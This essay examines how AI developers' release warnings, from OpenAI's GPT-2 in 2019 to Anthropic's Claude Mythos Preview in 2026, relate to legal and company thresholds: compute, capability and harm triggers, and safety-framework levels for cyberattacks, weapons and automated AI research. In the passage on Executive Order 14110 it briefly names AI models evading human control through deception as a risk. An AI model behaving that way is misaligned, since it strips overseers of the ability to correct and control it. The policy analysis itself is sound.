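# How "Too Dangerous to Release" Becomes a Regulatory Threshold for AI Models

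## What is a release warning, what is a threshold, and how could one lead to the other?

A release warning is an AI developer's public statement that it is withholding a model, or limiting who may use it, because of what the model could do. OpenAI issued one for its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic issued one for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A threshold is a line set in advance, in a statute, a government policy or a company's own safety policy, that triggers a duty or restriction when a model crosses it. Governments have been setting thresholds for AI since about 2023, and release warnings may be one source of them.

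"Too dangerous to release" is the usual shorthand for a release warning. A regulator can learn from it that people who have tested the model, at a company that would ordinarily want to sell it, expect harm from wide access. This is useful because nobody outside the company may have seen the model. But a regulator cannot apply the phrase to other models, because it does not include a scale of danger, a test, or the changes that would make release acceptable.

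The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a threshold of more than 10^25 operations used in training. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A developer can estimate the total before training starts and check it against its records afterwards, and two companies that calculate it the same way will agree on whether a model crosses the threshold. But the total doesn't measure what the model can do or whom it could hurt.

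### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that brings a duty or restriction into force. Triggers for AI models come in four kinds, and a single law often combines several.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later rounds of training towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examined an earlier California bill with the same compute figure. They called the figure a rough proxy because no finding in machine learning ties that amount of training to catastrophic risk. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI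 model that almost certainly fell outside the bill even though it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can complete a cyberattack unaided. This indicates danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a test of hacking skill doesn't measure who attacks, what they attack or how well the target defends itself. The damage depends on these factors too, which is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves.

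A harm threshold uses the size or likelihood of damage as its trigger. SB 53 sets one by defining "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition gives exact numbers for the damage but describes the likelihood only as "material", so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a risk is catastrophic under the law.

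The last kind is the relative definition, which covers a model because it matches or beats the best models of the day. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it can do at least as much as "the most advanced" general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A relative definition has no number to update, but if progress stalled, few new models would outperform the year-old ones, and the Forum's definition would cover almost nothing, however dangerous the existing models were. Brundage and colleagues concede that proxies such as compute and revenue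 are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers prefer them.

Lawyers also divide legal commands into rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance which cases it covers. A standard, such as "drive safely", leaves that to later judgment. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each requires. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide the details beforehand, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily work out how a rule applies to them. A compute threshold is close to a pure rule. "Foreseeable and material risk" is a standard with two numbers attached. A release warning is neither, because it has no legal force, but it is worded like a standard that the developer has applied once, to its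 own product.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and secrecy

Critics often call danger language vague, and the word covers three different complaints with different remedies.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again wouldn't settle the question. The philosopher Paul Grice, quoted in Lanius's *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, added the condition that the doubt must not come from ignorance of the facts. Suppose a model lets an amateur do in a day what used to take a skilled hacker a week. A regulator could have every test result and still not know whether that is "too dangerous". The phrase "meaningful uplift", common in company safety policies, has the same problem. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person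 could do without it. Jackson and colleagues accept that the phrase describes a real concern about biological weapons, but point out that it lacks the measure needed for consistent enforcement.

Vagueness is also different from breadth. "Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations" covers a great variety of models and is still fairly precise. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute figure leaves open, including whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data and whether to count a failed stretch of training twice. SB 53's definition mentions neither. Lanius notes that almost any expression has possible borderline cases, but what matters in law is how many actually arise. A compute figure produces far fewer of them than "dangerous" does, and a legislature can repair most of the gaps by adding a sentence.

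An expression is ambiguous when it has several possible meanings, and the speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which one was intended. "Dangerous" could mean permanently dangerous in anyone's hands, or dangerous only until defenders have had time to prepare. "Release" is even more ambiguous. A developer that gives a model to selected companies but not to the public has not released it in the everyday sense, but the law can still regulate that access. Under SB 53, the developer may well have deployed the model, because deploying means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, giving a model to "trusted partners" already counts as releasing it.

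A threshold can be secret, so that only some people know the test. In the same order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Whether a model is covered may have an exact answer, which a developer can get by asking the government. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such a case a relative borderline case, meaning that the question is clear and only the means of answering it are missing. A secret threshold gives the public about as little guidance as a vague warning. The secrecy may also hide vagueness, since nobody without access can tell whether the test depends on a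 score or on somebody's judgment.

### Four routes from warning to trigger

A warning contains no threshold, so it cannot simply turn into one. It could still lead to a trigger, or to the kind of restriction a trigger would bring, in at least four ways.

A release warning can lead to a threshold by setting the agenda. If a developer warns about hacking, officials who had been worried about something else can shift their attention to hacking and eventually write a threshold for it. The developer has then chosen what the threshold covers, although officials have decided where to set it. That subject can be narrow. For example, the benchmarking in Executive Order 14409 concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was expert in biology but poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold.

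Political scientists call an event that moves a problem up the policy agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), observed that people in government usually attend to a problem only after a push, which may be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland used a stricter definition in *After Disaster*, his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and argued in a later paper that Kingdon's idea was too broad. As Mowl (2005) summarizes Birkland's definition in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, the event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. A release warning fits Kingdon's version well, as a symbol, but fits Birkland's only in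 part. It can reveal possible future harm, but nothing has yet happened to anyone, and a developer can brief officials privately before publishing anything. Even a true focusing event does not always lead to new policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* says that such events open a "window of opportunity" for change and that they work differently in different fields.

A more direct route is through laws that make a company's own wording binding. Many developers publish safety frameworks, policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily, and notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. In California, one of those jurisdictions, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement,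 comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities. The company sets those thresholds itself and may change them, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A release warning becomes relevant under this law when it amounts to an announcement that a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds. The warning also becomes riskier to write, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

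Officials can also act on a warning without a threshold if they already have a broad enough power. Trump's order illustrates how this could happen alongside a formal scheme. Its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, but a separate clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. An agency that took a warning seriously could therefore use an existing power to restrict a model without deciding what level of capability is too high.

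Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes how an issue becomes a security issue through speech. Someone with standing presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and on that ground claims the right to measures outside ordinary political procedure. The attempt is only a "securitising move" until the relevant audience accepts it, which is more likely if the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things people already fear. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. An AI company is an unusual speaker because it is naming its own product as the threat, and it needs officials to take up the claim because it cannot order emergency measures itself. An investigator using this theory starts from what somebody said about an event, and so looks for different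 evidence than in focusing-event research, which starts from the event itself.

The last way a warning could lead to a threshold is through comparison. Developers tend to justify a warning by saying that the new model outperforms earlier ones, and a relative definition makes the same comparison the legal test. The EU uses such a definition. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model with high-impact capabilities poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the set of covered models may therefore change as the state of the art advances. Drafters can arrive at this comparison without having read a warning. But a company that has publicly claimed its model surpasses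 all others will find it awkward to argue later that the model does not match the most advanced ones.

### How to tell whether the words mattered

Four kinds of evidence can suggest that a warning influenced a threshold. The strongest is an official citing the warning as a reason for acting, although officials also cite convenient reasons for decisions they have already made. Shared wording is strong evidence if the phrase is distinctive, but weak if it is a common term such as "frontier" or "advanced". A match in subject, such as a cyber warning followed by a cyber threshold, is some evidence. The weakest is that the threshold came after the warning, but timing can rule out influence, because a warning cannot have shaped a draft that existed before it.

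The legal texts provide limited evidence of what influenced them. Executive Order 14409 does not name any company or model, so any case for influence has to rest on what officials said and did around it. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credited its understanding of the risk to the governor's expert report on frontier AI and testimony at hearings. It also described company frameworks as an industry best practice that not every developer followed consistently. The findings are decent evidence that company frameworks shaped the law, but they do not mention any release warning and so provide no evidence that warnings shaped it.

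The main rival explanation is that officials responded to the model's capability rather than to the warning. A model that can break into important systems would alarm a government however its maker described it, so the capability would explain both the warning and the threshold. If the two cover the same subject and appear close together, that fits this explanation as well as it fits the warning having influenced officials. A middle possibility is that a warning might help people who already wanted a threshold, and affect when they got it or what it covered more than whether they got it. Advocates use stories to establish what an event means, according to *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, and Birkland describes events as giving them better rhetorical material.

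The effect of a developer's warning is hard to separate from the effect of the model's capability because, before release, officials may know the capability only from the developer's account. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a related idea from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions have access to it. A developer with an unreleased model briefly holds something similar. The two effects are easier to distinguish when a capable model comes without a warning, or a warning comes without a capable model. If a rival company releases an equally capable model without a warning and officials treat it the same way, they were probably responding to the capability. A strong reaction to a warning about a model that later proves weak indicates that officials were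 responding to the warning. If a government tested the model itself, the date of its results matters more than the date of the announcement.

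## What did the GPT-2 warning of 2019 change?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more. About half its samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit. It also made factual errors, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

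In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. It did not estimate how likely these uses were or how much harm they would do, and did not say what finding would change its mind. It published a much smaller model and a technical paper, but not the training data, the training code or the full model's weights (the learned parameter values needed to run the model).

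OpenAI had promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the last version on November 5.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
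| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI's early posts gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Starting in May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

### Who wrote "too dangerous"?

OpenAI wrote "we are not releasing the trained model" and cited its concerns about malicious uses. Its post did not use the word "dangerous". A day later, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) in the *Independent* opened by reporting that the software was "too dangerous to make public, its creators say", and quoted OpenAI's milder explanation further down.

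The press had used similar language from the first day. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, and a wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release followed on February 14. OpenAI later said that it could not completely rule out that the model was dangerous, but had not meant to claim that it was, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI, because half of the email was about the system and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models.

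To a regulator, "known to be dangerous" would be a finding about one model, and somebody could ask to see the evidence, whereas "not known to be safe" would describe the developer's ignorance and apply to almost any new model.

### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many academic language researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported their view that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. One of them, Matt Gardner, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen results from the large model but no researcher Gardner knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

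Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built an open-source copy of GPT-2, made a more practical objection, that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best available tools for spotting text that the same models had written. OpenAI partly adopted this view in November, when it gave easier detection as a reason for publishing the full model.

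The decision also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI described its decision to restrict GPT-2 as an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity already did. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. By this reasoning, the experiment could succeed even if GPT-2 proved harmless, so critics who called the model unremarkable were partly answering a claim OpenAI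 had not made. But OpenAI had no agreed way to measure the risks for which it restricted the model. Clark conceded on Twitter that how to assess the risk of such a system, and who should do it, were open questions.

### What OpenAI found by November

OpenAI spent the nine months looking for misuse and asking outside researchers whether misuse was possible. Its main report was Solaiman and colleagues' *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), published in August and revised in November. Staff monitored anonymous forums known for disinformation and for organising hate movements. By August they had found no attempts at malicious use, but they had seen people use GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and build systems that answer medical questions.

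In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or cases of it happening. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own model without waiting for a release.

The partners showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) to produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's output. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples.

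In August, OpenAI wrote that findings like Cornell's made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it reported Cornell's average credibility scores, which were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Both reactions were reasonable, because people found the text convincing but the full model was barely more convincing than one already public. However, OpenAI had never said what score, or gap between scores, would have led it to withhold the model.

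OpenAI's figures on detection raise the same problem. In August it estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The requirement is so high because people write most of the text online, and a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written article in twenty would make 50,000 false accusations per million such articles. By November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI said was not good enough to use alone. OpenAI published the full model anyway, so the August figure had not been a condition of release.

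Other considerations mattered more. In May OpenAI listed the factors behind its choice, including how easily people could use each version, how soon others might replicate it and how much demand there was for good uses, but it didn't say how it weighed them. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Withholding the full model for the last few months can therefore have done little to stop others from getting the capability. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse. A regulator would need to make that comparison to apply OpenAI's reasoning to another company's model.

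### The effect on publication practice

Other developers copied the method within months. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, held back its large GPT-2-based model in May. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with the larger versions of Grover, their own text generator. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. It explained at the time that this matched the public sizes of Grover and GPT-2, which is good evidence that the precedent influenced its choice.

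Even people who doubted the warning saw some use in staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

The practice outlasted GPT-2, in altered forms. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and in 2020 began offering access through an online service, where it could monitor how people used the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during staged releases, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. It also observed that eight months of testing had exposed only some of GPT-2's capabilities and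 limitations. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how the method can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

All of this was voluntary. A developer that disagreed could simply publish, and several did.

### What reached policy

In 2019, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically and "to measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems". It did not propose licences or a limit on release. That June, it testified in Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text.

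The first US federal text to define a class of potentially dangerous general-purpose models came more than four years later. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is in section 3 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

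- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses. The definition contained no test for "serious" or "high levels", but officials did not have to apply those words at first. The order directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results, but they did not need permission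 to release a model.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The 10^26 figure survives in state law, including California's SB 53.

GPT-2 and OpenAI do not appear in the order's statement of purpose, principles or definitions, so any case for a link rests on resemblance, which is weak. Both texts express concern about misuse without specifying how much is too much, but "serious risk" is common legal language, and "dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. None of the order's three examples concerns fake news, impersonation or spam, and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have been far too small to meet the order's definition. OpenAI's fears in 2019 are closer to another part of the order, on labelling AI-generated content. But that part also covers images, audio and video, and by 2023 officials could see for themselves what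 ChatGPT and image generators produced.

The warning more plausibly influenced the later debate through the people involved. Clark moved to Anthropic and kept urging governments to track AI capabilities, in congressional testimony and at the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, as Clark recounts in *GPT2, Five Years On*. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who were credited with Clark and four others on the 2019 post, also helped found Anthropic, which issued the Mythos warning in 2026. The episode may have shaped how these people thought about releases, but that would not show that the warning produced the order's threshold.

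### Was the warning right?

Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. The article quotes Clark's retrospective at length. Clark wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risk do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Clark considered this a serious problem for anyone using such forecasts to justify present policy, and warned that governments rarely give back powers they have gained. Clark still supported the original request that governments measure capabilities.

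In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It attributed this caution to an old belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump, for which developers had to practise. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this. Nolan (2025) reported his objections in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said that no part of the decision had assumed a sudden jump, that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. His larger worry was that OpenAI would now keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

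The lack of observed misuse in 2019 cannot settle this dispute, because it is what one would expect if GPT-2 was harmless, if the delay gave people time to prepare, or if the monitoring missed what happened. OpenAI could have made the warning testable by stating in advance, for example, how many automated disinformation campaigns using the 774-million-parameter version would lead it to withhold the full model. Finding none would then have been at least some evidence against the warning. Without such a statement, OpenAI could look back on the nine months as excessive caution, while Brundage could see caution that had little downside and that the field learned from.

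## How exact are the thresholds in company safety frameworks?

A company safety framework should specify in advance which findings about a model would change how its developer handles it, a question OpenAI left open in 2019. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI published its own in December.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Companies were to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). That sentence gives no figure for "severe" or "intolerable", so each company had to define them itself. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's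 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow similar steps. The developer names a danger, such as a novice using a model to make a biological weapon, and works out how it could happen. It then defines a capability threshold, which is roughly the minimum a model would have to be able to do to pose that danger. It tests the model, ideally thoroughly enough to bring out everything the model can do, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection for the model's weights. Some developers also promise to stop deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

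OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Most of the judgment comes when the developer compares test results with the threshold. The threshold usually describes what people could do with the model, but the test produces a score, so somebody has to decide whether that score means the threshold has been met. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

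### Cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. The table gives the main condition in each company's framework, with Anthropic's entry updated to the latest version.

| Company and text | Level | What a model must do to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | No cyber threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
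| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or attack hardened targets in novel ways when given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Level 1 | Give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but two weeks later it was still using the framework's Critical level to classify a new model.

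OpenAI's High level covers models that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The threshold includes no test for whether a target is reasonably hardened, so it is unclear whether a company network with up-to-date software but nobody watching it would count. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High level "pretty vague" and objected that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. The wording leaves some room for that case because it introduces automation with the word "including", but a developer could defend a narrower reading in which only automation counts.

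The Critical level is more specific. One way for a model to reach it is to produce working exploits for zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. It must do this at every level of severity and in many critical systems. People could argue about "many", but a model that finds one serious flaw in one web browser has clearly not met this standard.

Google DeepMind's level is a harm threshold, which depends on how much more damage attackers would do with the model than in a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think it describes roughly the same danger as OpenAI's High level, but they point out that a model could reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level because the two companies measure different things.

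Anthropic's safety policy had a cyber category until February 2026. Version 2.2 described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category without specifying either. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but no result obliges it to add safeguards. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview soon afterwards, its policy had no cyber threshold that could have required it to do so.

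### One test result under three frameworks

Suppose a developer has a new model attack a simulated company network ten times, and it completes the whole intrusion three times. Anterola and colleagues discuss a real test of this kind, in which an attack takes 32 steps.

The attack fails if any step fails, so the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step. A model that gets past each step 96% of the time completes all 32 about 27% of the time, while one that gets past each step 99% of the time completes them about 72% of the time. A small improvement at each step could therefore turn a model that sometimes succeeds into one that usually does, and a developer that treats a success rate of three in ten as comfortably low may have little time to prepare.

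The model has carried out an operation from start to finish, so it reaches the High level in OpenAI's framework if three successes in ten count as "automating" and the simulated network was "reasonably hardened". Three successes may be enough, because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. But the result is weaker evidence if nobody was defending the network, since failed attempts against a real company might alert its staff. If OpenAI rates the model High, it must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and deciding what is sufficient takes another judgment. The result would not show that the model is Critical, because the test used one simulated network rather than many real critical systems, and the attack may not have been novel.

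Under Google DeepMind's framework, the score is only one of the inputs. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $1 million. If the model raises the success rate from 2% to 5%, expected harm rises from $20 million to $50 million. The additional harm is $30 million, and the threshold has no figure to show whether that is "severe scale".

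Real inputs would be much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also warn that success on a practice network does not directly estimate success in real crime. Two companies could fill these gaps with different assumptions and reach different answers from the same test result.

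Under Anthropic's policy, nothing follows automatically, but the company might still restrict the model because the policy allows it to take precautions that no threshold requires.

### Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make weapons. OpenAI's High level is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and deploy weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and again to additional expected harm at severe scale.

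These thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one without crossing the other. A model that helped a novice grow a dangerous pathogen, but not spread it, might cross only OpenAI's threshold, because Anthropic's includes deployment. The terms "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" are also vague, so better experiments would not always show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI measures a model's help against a precise baseline, the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents the threshold from rising as AI improves. If a company compared each new model only with rival models already on sale, a model could help a novice a great deal and still appear to add almost nothing.

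Anthropic's second weapons threshold, for novel weapons, is more exact. It covers a model that can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of them. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and footnotes in the current policy explain its main terms:

- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.
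- The scarce experts number, for example, in the hundreds worldwide.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

Anthropic still has to judge whether a model "can functionally substitute" for an expert, and the policy does not name a test for this. But people would probably disagree less about whether a model meets this threshold than about whether it would "significantly help".

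OpenAI's Critical level also covers novel weapons. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Because the second condition includes regulated threats, a model could meet it without inventing anything new.

### AI research

The thresholds for AI research come closest to being numerical. Companies set them because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on other dangers faster than companies can prepare for them.

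Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first requires that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI is improving at double both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

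In the policy's example of doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic took several attempts to reach this wording. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and chose the pace of progress in version 3.1. In July 2026, version 3.4 specified that the threshold would not be met if progress held steady but would have been far slower without AI, a case the earlier text had not settled. Anthropic said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

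A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. A model could therefore speed up research enough to meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well below OpenAI's Critical level.

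Anthropic's threshold had its first serious test in August, after the July revision, when the company reported that leading indicators pointed to acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted evidence, compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded that the threshold had apparently been crossed.

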